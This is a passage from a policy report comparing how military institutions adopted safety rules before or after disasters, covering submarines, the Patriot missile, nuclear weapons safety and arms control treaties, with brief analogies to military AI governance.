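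Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the 40 years before Sullivan testified, but it lost only one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The submarine was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan thought certification would not have saved it. The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because the earlier period includes primitive boats and the figures don't allow for how many submarines were at sea. Better ships and training must have prevented some losses too. Still, it is hard to explain 40 years without the loss of a certified submarine unless SUBSAFE also prevented some.

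### The Patriot's clock

Engineers designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe and expected each battery to move after a few hours. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army left batteries running in one place for days and used them against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft.

The system's computer counted time in tenths of a second and had to convert the count into seconds to predict where a Scud would be next. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. Each tenth therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the error was 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel hundreds of metres. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) calculated how far the error moved the area that the radar searched.

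| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders to their Patriot systems because they feared the recorders would shut the systems down, but Israeli commanders did attach them. On 11 February 1991 the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the search area after eight hours. The office knew that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach that limit after 20 hours (8 × 50/20), but nobody at the office worked this out.

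Engineers corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later the office warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long, because it assumed nobody ran a battery for that long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in about 90 seconds. On 25 February a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud arrived. The battery did not fire, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

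The Army had already corrected the clock error before the deaths, but the new software had not reached the battery, and the warning sent to operators did not say how many hours of continuous use were unsafe. After the war, the project office ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only after long use. It could have run this test years earlier. GAO does not report that anyone was given new authority to stop a battery with a known fault from operating. In a later review, GAO found that approaches to testing military software were still often flawed, and that some programmes had not tested the whole system working together.

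The Army may also have overestimated how well the Patriot worked. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two main documents did not support the project manager's claim of success against 70% of the Scuds.

### The friendly aircraft of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an American fighter and a British one, killing three crew members. In a third incident, a Patriot battery tracked another American fighter, and the pilot bombed the battery's radar, Fox News reported. The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the defense secretary, to study the system's performance.

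The Defense Science Board (2005) found three shortcomings. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot batteries exchanged too little data with other radars and aircraft, so a crew could have almost no outside help in identifying what it saw. The batteries also ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software. In the two shootdowns, Patriot had classified one fighter as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars.

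Automation made sense for the war the designers had imagined, in which missiles would arrive too quickly for people to judge each one. In Iraq, there were nine threatening ballistic missiles and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Even if the software had recognised every real missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been friendly aircraft. Operators who trust such a system will usually be right, but they may kill people on their own side when it raises a false alarm.

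The board recommended repairing the identification system, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It could not order anyone to carry out these proposals. The board also called the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, judging that it had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. Such a record gives an army less reason to take a system out of service. Giving operators more control also slows decisions, which could let missiles through in a heavier attack.

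### What turned an accident into a lasting rule

| Fault | Early warning | Remedy | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedoes running deep | Muddy torpedoes, 1938 | Official correction, August 1942 | About four years |
| Magnetic exploder | Physicist's report, 1939 | Order to switch it off, summer 1943 | About four years |
| Submarine pipe joints | *Barbel* flooding, November 1960 | SUBSAFE, June 1963 | Two and a half years |
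| Patriot clock | Israeli data, 11 February 1991 | Software reaches Dhahran, 26 February 1991 | 15 days |
| Identifying friendly aircraft | Exercises before 2003 | Still needed when the board finished in June 2004 | More than a year |

The Patriot clock error had the quickest remedy and the clearest cause, since an engineer could show it on paper. But a clear cause can encourage a narrow response. The Army corrected the calculation and tested for similar faults. The Navy could not be sure what had sunk the *Thresher*, so it had to address everything that might have contributed, including pipe joints, ballast systems and record-keeping. Investigators apparently need to agree on what was unsafe to produce a lasting rule, even if they can't agree on what happened.

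The victims in all three cases were on the military's own side, so these cases can't show whether deaths among foreign civilians would have the same effect. The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme is a better guide to that. Even deaths on the military's own side were not always enough, since the 28 at Dhahran led to no equivalent of SUBSAFE. The submarine force is unusual in how much it exposes designers to the danger. Seventeen civilians died on the *Thresher*, most of them shipyard employees. Designers and senior managers still routinely sail on sea trials, so they have much more to lose from a failure than a programme manager who has moved to another job.

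A shipyard can't easily drop SUBSAFE to save money, because the requirements are part of its contract. But the Navy did not protect the staff who check compliance, and a rule can stay in force while becoming steadily less useful if the budget for enforcing it is cut. From 1998 the command responsible for submarine engineering hired more than 1,000 engineers, for a net gain of only 300, and further cuts followed. Sullivan told Congress that he was worried about the command's ability to supervise construction and maintenance.

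The power to stop work is the clearest difference between SUBSAFE and the other cases, but using it to explain why the rule survived risks circularity, because the power is part of the rule. The *Thresher* offers a better comparison, because the ship was built to two standards. After a one-inch pipe on the ship failed at a brazed joint in May 1961, Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, required welded joints in every nuclear system exposed to seawater and in pipes that merely passed through the reactor compartment. Elsewhere on the ship, the president of the court of inquiry told Congress, workers had treated design criteria as goals instead of requirements. Both parts of the ship belonged to the same Navy facing the same Soviet threat, but the part under an official with the authority and the will to insist got the stricter rule two years before the disaster.

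Rickover's organisation also acted too late in one case. It had already developed a procedure for using the heat left in a reactor after a shutdown to drive a submarine to the surface, but did not approve it for general use until after the *Thresher* sank. A strong owner makes early action more likely on the hazards he takes seriously.

It also helped that sea pressure at 1,300 feet is the same in peace and war. An ordinary training dive can expose a bad joint, and every later dive tests whether the rule works. The Mark 14 and the Patriot met their hardest conditions only in combat. The same is true of image recognisers and targeting software, unless peacetime testers supply an opponent who tries to fool them.

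Even strong safety rules weaken over time. The psychologist James Reason (1997) argues that accidents can produce dramatic conversions to safety but that these are often short-lived, and that a safety culture grows out of repeated practice. SUBSAFE's history supports both points. A review in the mid-1980s found complacency, and people were again treating standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had ordered an evaluation in 1984 and set up an independent safety and audit office in 1985. The Navy now plays staff a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing during annual training.

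### Hazards that never became disasters

This section includes all three cases because something went badly wrong, which biases the sample. Suppose an armed force knows of 100 faults. It corrects 80 early, and five of the other 20 kill people before it corrects them. A historian who looks only at the disasters will find five rules, all written after deaths, and may conclude that the force never acts in time. A force that corrected nothing early but was luckier could have the same five disasters.

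These cases include several early corrections that are now largely forgotten. The Bureau of Ordnance replaced an unreliable turbine mounting in its destroyer torpedo before the war. Rickover changed his welding rules after a leak that killed no one. The Navy also strengthened SUBSAFE without losing another submarine, though the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency to a review already under way. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, the admiral, a later head of Rickover's programme, credited the programme's 55 years of success to a culture of safety. He was praising his own organisation, but a history of accidents would contain almost no trace of such a record.

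Disasters that led to no lasting rule are easily forgotten, which also creates a bias in the other direction. The Navy lost at least 15 submarines outside combat before the *Thresher* without creating anything like SUBSAFE, though some of those losses may have led to smaller changes. Anyone who looks only at disasters that led to programs like SUBSAFE will overestimate how reliably disasters produce reform.

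The accident record can therefore show that armed forces sometimes ignore good warnings until people die, and can suggest why, but it cannot show how often this happens. To estimate that, researchers would have to start with a list of warnings, such as every serious fault that testers reported in one year, and follow each one until somebody corrected it, waived it or suffered the consequences. The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill could supply such a list for military AI, if units report their near misses.

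## Nuclear weapons safety before and after accidents

In the 1960s the United States adopted some nuclear weapons safety measures before anything had gone wrong and others only afterwards. It put coded locks on warheads in Europe although nobody had misused one. But it stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock only in 1968, after several had crashed. Because the same government made both decisions about similar weapons, the difference between them is easier to explain than the difference between the Mark 14 and SUBSAFE.

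### Coded locks for weapons in allied hands

By 1960 some American nuclear bombs were on quick-reaction alert with allied air forces in Europe, though American law required the United States to keep custody of them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, suspected that this custody was largely a fiction and that the allies in effect shared possession. Some of its members toured European bases in December 1960 and sent President Kennedy a summary of their findings on 15 February 1961, without waiting for the committee to organise for the new session.

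The physicist Harold Agnew went with them as scientific adviser. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, had recently shown him a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses, as Stevens explains in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). The engineers had developed it as a safety device for demolition charges, which don't fly and so can't use a sensor that detects flight. Agnew saw that the same switch could keep a warhead unusable until somebody sent the correct code. This idea became the permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon.

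Three high-level committees studied the lock, and some did not recommend it because they considered existing security sufficient. One committee, under the retired general Earl Partridge, found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control but wanted steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allies, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020). The armed services also insisted on the word "permissive" in place of Sandia's "prescribed". Stevens saw this as a sign of the struggle between civilian and military control. He spent three decades at Sandia, so his account of the services' motives may be one-sided. But he also recalls that a physicist who kept advocating more advanced locks could not get clearance for a later tour of NATO sites, and that people openly gave his advocacy as the reason.

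Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and the advice behind it from Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser. Wiesner listed four possible aims:

- to stop a single deranged person from using a weapon
- to meet the legal and political requirements for American control
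- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or battle
- to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already partly met the first aim, and that no available lock could fully achieve the last. The cheapest of his five options, covering Jupiter missiles and allied aircraft on alert, would cost $2.9 million and be complete by June 1963. Kennedy chose the most expensive, which would cover every weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American forces, for $23.4 million by August 1964. Wiesner also reported general agreement that a rushed lock would not make the weapons less reliable.

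Early action was easier because members of Congress had seen the problem for themselves, the device already existed, and it did little to reduce the weapon's usefulness. In terms of the earlier inequality, waiting would do little harm and the possible loss was enormous. The president could also order the locks over the services' objections, and in March 1963 the government gave the project the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963).

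### The Minuteman codes

Wiesner pointed out that the American officer guarding a weapon could hold its combination, which would leave the weapon as ready to use as before. But then the lock would not stop that officer from using the weapon. The dispute over Minuteman, a nuclear missile based in silos in the United States, is about this weakness.

Kennedy's order covered weapons for NATO. Department of Defense officials put off a decision on permissive links for the Minuteman missile until they had a feasibility report (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). Minuteman grew to a force of 1,000 while Robert McNamara was defense secretary, according to *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer. Blair claimed that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was eight zeros and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that such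 a code "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman.

In his reply, Blair (2015) cited the technical manual in force in June 1973, which instructed crews to keep the eight code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch that enabled the missiles, but none for entering a different code first. The official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, describes a 1977 programme to remove the launch enable code from the control centres. After that, a crew could unlock the missiles only with a code sent in the launch order.

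This evidence strongly favours Blair. The manuals can't prove what happened in every control centre, but the command's history supports the more important part of his claim, that crews already had everything they needed to launch. The rules still required two people to be present, and crews had no authority to launch on their own.

The 1977 change was a by-product of saving money. The command wanted fewer crews, so each would be on duty more often, and it decided to let one crew member sleep during a shift. With only one person awake, it needed a technical barrier to replace the second person's oversight. Today's crews depend on codes supplied by the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

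### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

The Strategic Air Command kept armed B-52 bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961, one bomber's right wing failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The aircraft broke up, three of its eight crew members died, and two hydrogen bombs fell.

The crew had left both bombs set to "safe", but the break-up started some of the mechanical steps that normally lead to an explosion. One bomb's parachute opened, and it landed intact. It had depended on its arming switch, which was still at "safe", to prevent an explosion. The other bomb fell freely and broke apart. The force of the crash had moved its arming switch to "armed" by the time the bomb hit the ground, according to History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*.

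An H-bomb that nearly detonated on the East Coast in 1961 would have been about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, as quoted in Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013).

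Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bombs' response to the accident, and the Air Force was due to install it from a kit. After the crash, officials took all bombs of this type out of service until they had the modification. By the report's definition, the crash was a forcing event, although officials acted decisively afterwards. Stevens knew of no procedure, then or for decades afterwards, for promptly checking that the services had installed such safety modifications.

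The armed flights continued. In January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft and crashed near Palomares in Spain, and in January 1968 one crashed near Thule in Greenland. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered plutonium. The Pentagon then ended the flights, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). The crashes may not have been the only reason, since by then the United States had hundreds of missiles in protected silos and needed airborne bombers less.

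Sandia had also failed for years to act on an internal warning. In 1965 Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its California site, wrote a paper on the need for reform. A manager withdrew it and asked for specific cases. Another manager refused to publish the rewritten version in 1967, though Sandia circulated it to selected reviewers. In February 1968, the month after Thule, a Sandia vice president held what Stevens believes was the laboratory's first management review of nuclear safety. Sandia set up a nuclear safety department that summer.

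### The limits of 1968

On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that worked with the Atomic Energy Commission, issued numerical limits on the probability of accidental detonation. He had begun discussing them with Sandia in 1967, before the Thule accident of January 1968, because of a flaw in the wording of the old requirement.

A typical requirement at the time limited the chance of a premature nuclear explosion to one in a million, without specifying one in a million of what. Walske worried that people could read it as applying to each weapon. With 10,000 weapons, the chance of an explosion somewhere in the stockpile would then be about

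10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

which no politician would accept. A limit of one in a billion for each weapon reduces this to one in 100,000. Engineers could not promise as much for a burning aircraft, so Walske set a separate limit for accidents. The limits on failures of a weapon's components apply before the weapon receives its arming or launch signal.

| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear explosion |
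|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in 1 billion per weapon, over its lifetime |
| Accident or other abnormal conditions | 1 in 1 million per weapon, for each accident or exposure |
| The weapon's high explosive goes off at any one point | 1 in 1 million chance of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT |

The main answer to the first two limits was enhanced nuclear detonation safety, which Sandia developed in 1972. It puts the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes only after an operator sends a specific coded signal, and the other only after a sensor detects the motion of a real flight. Older switches responded to a simple 28-volt signal, which damaged wiring could supply by chance. The weapon also cannot detonate without a component called a weak link, which heat or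 crushing destroys before the strong links can fail.

Each strong link should block unintended power in all but one accident in 1,000. If the links fail independently, both will fail in only one accident in a million. This makes the accident limit at least partly testable. By the earlier formula, engineers would need almost three million trials without a failure to test a whole weapon against that limit, but only 2,995 to test one link against its limit of one in 1,000.

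The multiplication works only if the links are independent. If one accident in 10,000 produced a shock that defeated both links, the risk would be at least 100 times the limit, however well each link performed alone. A panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reviewed the stockpile for Congress and concluded in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990) that nobody could confirm such small risks for every possible accident. It recommended finding the largest sources of danger and removing them.

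### How long older weapons stayed in service

Walske's limits became requirements for future weapons but did not force anyone to modify or retire weapons already in service. He expected them to add no development time or cost. The first bomb with the new safety design entered the stockpile in 1977, and around 1990 only 52% of American nuclear weapons had it. The rest did not meet the limits, which were then 22 years old. A 1985 review found it "distressing" that the government had identified technical improvements in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

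Most of the money for the stockpile went to new weapons, and officials left old ones unmodified because they expected to replace them. When replacements came late, the old weapons stayed in service. One was the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile that bombers carried. From 1974, experts warned repeatedly that a fire on an alert bomber could scatter the missile's plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon didn't take the missile off alert bombers until June 1990.

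Another improvement was insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. Ordinary high explosive in a warhead can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, while insensitive explosive needs an impact of at least 1,200. If the explosive in one warhead detonates, it can contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind with plutonium. But insensitive explosive has only two-thirds of the energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it. At the start of 1990, a quarter of the stockpile had it.

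The Navy rejected it in 1983 for the main warhead of its Trident II missile. Using it would have required cutting the missile's range by perhaps 10%, carrying seven warheads instead of eight, or making each warhead somewhat less powerful. Officials thought the safety gain would be minor because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. They had considered the trade-off, but the Drell panel thought the end of the Cold War and new doubts about handling accidents were reasons to reconsider it.

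Armed forces can also bypass safety devices. The first bomb with strong links, the B61-5, was due to stand alert in Europe on ageing F-4 aircraft that could not send the coded signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send the signal when they entered the code for the permissive action link. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch when loading the bombs, so they stood alert with only one of their two strong links in use. A count of weapons with the new design would therefore have overstated how many had both links in use.

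No new accident prompted the reforms of 1990. Better computers had allowed the laboratories to simulate explosions in three dimensions, and the results showed that some warheads were riskier than anyone had expected. When the government learned of a serious fault in nuclear artillery shells, it quickly modified them. But insiders had long known that the SRAM-A missile was dangerous, and what changed was that the public found out. *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reports that officials told the Senate in May that every weapon was now safe, but testimony from the directors of the weapons laboratories cast doubt on this. The missile came off alert bombers two weeks later.

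The panel also found that the service using a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and that most of their members reported to that service. It proposed joint "red teams", drawn from the weapons laboratories and the military, to look for faults. Nobody developing a weapon would be allowed on the red team that reviewed it, and the team could take unresolved disputes as far as the two cabinet secretaries responsible. In any dispute, the weapon would have to be proved safe. Five years later the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* judged that the panel's concerns were mostly resolved, partly because weapons had been retired. The end of the Cold War had led to the retirement of many of the weapons that had not been fixed.

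### Sagan's two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the nuclear record to compare two theories of accidents. One of them, high-reliability theory, comes from studies of organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few disasters. According to this theory, an organisation can run a hazardous technology very safely if its leaders put safety first and it has backups for people and equipment, trains staff to act well without waiting for orders, and learns from mistakes.

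Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, is more pessimistic. It holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex, so that small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Backups may add to the danger by making the system harder to understand. Sagan added organisational politics to the theory. People have other goals besides safety, and those who fear blame hide their errors.

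The Strategic Air Command was disciplined, well funded and intensely aware of the danger, so high-reliability theory should have fitted it well. But in archives and interviews Sagan found many close calls, as well as reports that played them down, and he concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better. For example, the crew of the bomber that crashed at Thule was there partly to watch an early-warning radar and, if it went silent, to report whether there had been an attack. If the plane had hit the radar base and a bomb had exploded, the bomber and the radar would have gone silent together, as in a Soviet attack, so this backup could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent.

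The strongest evidence on the other side is that no American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, the physicist Ray Kidder called this 45-year record perfect. But if each year counts as one trial, 45 years without an explosion rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 6%. However, a theory that accidents will happen "eventually" is hard to disprove, and its supporters can count a near miss as evidence even when a safety device worked.

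The later history supports Sagan's claims about politics and learning more than his claim that accidents are inevitable. Insiders knew of several remedies for years, but other priorities delayed their adoption. Strong links also show that engineers can make a dangerous system simpler. The barrier is meant to stop stray electricity whatever path it takes through a wrecked aircraft, so engineers don't try to predict every path.

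### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nuclear weapons safety and military AI have close institutional parallels. In both cases, the service that wants the capability has a large say in how much safety to give up for it, and crews can work around safeguards that exist on paper. Both have also had staffing gaps. The Energy Department's top nuclear weapons post was vacant or held by an acting official for more than three years before October 1990, and most posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI office were empty in early 2026.

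Nuclear weapons and military AI are much less alike as technologies. The American government owned all American warheads, including those it placed with allies, and could recall a whole type after Goldsboro. AI companies sell similar models to many customers, and armies can buy cheap drones by the thousand. A warhead design may stay the same for decades, so test results remain useful, but a supplier may replace an AI model every month.

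Failure is also easier to define for a nuclear weapon than for a targeting system. Everyone agrees on what an accidental nuclear explosion is, but people may disagree for years about whether software caused a bad strike. Nobody can directly confirm a one-in-a-million risk of an explosion, but engineers can test a strong link in fire and under impact. Targeting software is harder to test because an enemy, unlike a fire, will look for ways to fool an image recogniser.

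Most of these differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons were, and even the nuclear stockpile took decades to bring up to standard. However, AI is easier to update, because a software correction can reach thousands of machines in a day, while technicians have to modify warheads one at a time. The 18 years it took to fit Sandia's design to about half the stockpile are therefore a poor guide to how long AI corrections would take, though even a quick correction needs testing.

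Coded locks are the best example of early action, but they would prevent few of the failures that worry people about military AI. A lock only stops someone from using a weapon without permission, so it would not help when an authorized officer approves a strike because the software has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier.

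## International limits on weapons before and after their use in war

President Kennedy could order coded locks for American warheads, but not for Soviet ones. Limiting a rival's weapons requires an agreement. Governments have made some of these agreements before a weapon's first large-scale use in war, and others decades afterwards.

Four dates help to compare these limits: the first prominent call for a limit, the first large-scale use of the weapon (or, for agreements on communication and conduct, the first serious crisis), the agreement, and the point when most members began to visibly comply with it.

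| Agreement | First warning | First large use or crisis | Date agreed | Real compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg Declaration on exploding bullets | 1867–68 | None before the ban | December 1868 | Mostly from the start, with breaches in later wars |
| Hague Declaration on gas shells | 1899 | April 1915 | July 1899 | Untested at first, then failed in 1915 |
| Geneva Protocol on gas | 1899 | April 1915 | June 1925 | Partial; inspections only since 1997 |
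| Washington–Moscow hotline | 1960 | October 1962 | June 1963 | August 1963 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 1968 | 1967 | May 1972 | From 1972, with lapses |
| Protocol on blinding lasers | 1986 | None before the ban | October 1995 | From 1995 |
| Anti-personnel mine treaty | 1974 | Second World War | December 1997 | From 1999 among members, five of which have since left |
| Cluster munition treaty | 1974 | Second World War, then Laos from 1964 | May 2008 | From 2010 among members |

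Three of the eight agreements came before large-scale use of the weapons they limited, and one of those collapsed in the first major war that tested it. Eight hand-picked agreements are too few to estimate a success rate. The list leaves out, for example, the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which governments agreed to before anyone had put one there.

### Early bans on weapons that few armies wanted

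In 1863 Russia developed a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, for blowing up ammunition wagons. By 1867 it had a version that also exploded inside a human body. An ordinary bullet already put a soldier out of action, so the new one added suffering without much military advantage. The Russian government did not want to use the new bullet or let others benefit from it, so it invited other states to St Petersburg to ban it. The resulting declaration covers exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams, so armies kept their artillery shells, which they valued much more. The declaration set up no inspections, and in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 each side accused the other of violating it, but neither had much to gain from a violation.

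Governments agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army had a working gas shell, so renouncing it was easy. Captain Alfred Mahan, an American naval delegate, refused to support the ban because, without a working shell, nobody could judge how useful one might be.

By the spring of 1915 Germany had reason to use gas, because the western front was deadlocked, shells were scarce, and German chemical companies could supply chlorine in bulk. On 22 April German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. The German government could claim that it had kept to the declaration, because a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain released chlorine that September, and both sides were soon firing gas shells.

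Delegates at the same 1899 conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, in case balloons became useful. When governments came to renew the ban in 1907, flight looked much more promising, and Germany, France and Russia did not sign.

Blinding lasers are the best modern example of an early ban. Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) spent several years collecting medical and military evidence. By 1995 the United States was developing a laser that soldiers could carry, and a Chinese company was advertising one that could damage eyes from kilometres away. The Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban that September, and governments adopted the protocol in October.

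The protocol took away little that armies needed. It bans only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept their laser range-finders and target designators, even though these can damage eyes by accident. They could also use smoke, gunfire or temporary dazzling against an enemy's sights. Rich armies had another reason to agree, because cheap blinding lasers would have threatened their own pilots. Nobody inspects for such weapons, but their use would be hard to hide if many soldiers had burned retinas.

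### Gas after the First World War

Gas had killed about 90,000 people by 1918, and governments returned to the subject at a conference on the arms trade in 1925. The United States proposed a ban on exporting gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them defenceless against countries that had one, so the delegates banned the use of gas in war instead. This ban, the Geneva Protocol, let countries keep their stocks, and many governments joined on condition that they could use gas in retaliation if attacked with it.

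In practice, this made the protocol a promise not to use gas first. It failed where the victim could not retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 although both countries were parties, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used it in China. In Europe, both sides entered the Second World War with large stocks but did not use them on the battlefield, mainly because each expected the other to retaliate. Inspections came only with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, 82 years after Ypres. Syria used chemical weapons even after joining the convention.

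### Agreements about communication and conduct

The hotline between Washington and Moscow followed the Cuban missile crisis much more quickly. People had proposed a direct line before the crisis, including the editor of the American magazine *Parade* in a 1960 open letter, but the Soviet Union preferred to treat such measures as part of general disarmament. Then, in October 1962, the American government needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev while both countries were preparing for war. The two governments signed an agreement the following June, and the line opened on 30 August 1963.

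The Cuban missile crisis counts as a forcing event because the teleprinters and cables needed for the Washington–Moscow hotline already existed. Neither side had to give up a weapon or trust the other to set up the hotline, and operators tested it by exchanging messages every hour. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the two governments used it to explain what their fleets were doing in the Mediterranean.

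American and Soviet ships and aircraft were harassing each other at sea in the late 1960s. An American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in May 1967. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. By then the Soviet navy had grown and had much more to lose from collisions.

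Under the agreement, captains must not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and must signal their intentions when manoeuvring close by. It sets no minimum distance between ships, because the US Navy wanted to keep watching Soviet vessels up close, and it doesn't cover submerged submarines. The two navies also meet privately every year to review complaints. Incidents became less common but did not stop. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

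An agreement on conduct has a large advantage for military AI because each side can observe the other's conduct without inspecting its software. A ship's captain, for example, can see another ship's gun turning towards him without knowing anything about the software that controls it. The 2021 CNAS paper therefore suggested such an agreement for autonomous systems. It could cover how uncrewed vessels signal and how close they come to other vessels.

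### Mines and cluster munitions

Armies laid millions of mines in the Second World War. In 1974, Sweden and several other governments proposed limits on some mines and a ban on cluster munitions, but the mine treaty came in 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty in 2008. Mines are cheap and can defend ground when soldiers are scarce, while a cluster munition scatters small bombs over an area that would otherwise take many shells to cover. Most of the civilian harm came after the fighting, often in poor countries, so the armies that used these weapons seldom had to deal with it.

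Campaigners and doctors changed this in the 1990s by making the injuries public. A 1996 study for the ICRC also found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had decided battles. Governments tightened the rules on mines in consensus-based UN talks that year, but a group led by Canada thought the result too weak and negotiated a full ban outside those talks. Norway took the same route to a ban on cluster munitions after Israel fired huge numbers of them into southern Lebanon in 2006.

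Leaving the consensus forum let willing governments move quickly without the United States, Russia and China, which have joined neither treaty. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed tens of millions of mines but kept some substitutes, such as anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions look useful again. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the mine treaty in 2025 and early 2026, and Lithuania also left the cluster munition treaty. Russia and Ukraine never joined that second treaty, and both have used cluster munitions in the war. The United States supplied some of Ukraine's.

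### When it pays to break a limit

A simple inequality can express how military usefulness and verification work together. Suppose a government secretly breaks a limit and gains g each month until its rival finds out. The rival has a chance d of finding out in any month, which takes 1/d months on average. It then retaliates or abandons the limit too, at a cost of L to the cheat. Breaking the limit pays, on average, if

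g / d > L

Take L as 12, in arbitrary units. These invented numbers give three cases:

| Breach | g | d | Expected gain (g/d) | Pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming guns at another ship | 1 | 100% | 1 | No |
| Secretly building a weapon of little use | 0.1 | 5% | 2 | No |
| Secretly changing the software in a useful weapon | 1 | 5% | 20 | Yes |

Blinding lasers resemble the second row. Germany's decision to use gas in 1915 fits neither of the first two rows, because everyone saw the gas immediately. Its commanders hoped for a large gain and underestimated L, since they doubted that the Allies could retaliate on the same scale. The inequality leaves out conscience and domestic law, which also restrain governments, and it assumes that the rival will react. A useful substitute lowers g, because the government then gains less from the forbidden weapon.

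Autonomous weapons are close to the third row. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so software that finishes the attack is valuable exactly when remote control, the obvious substitute, fails. An inspector could take the drone apart and still not know whether a software update will later let it choose targets. Victims' injuries don't reveal its use either, as they do with a blinding laser, because an explosive charge makes the same wound whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

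### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

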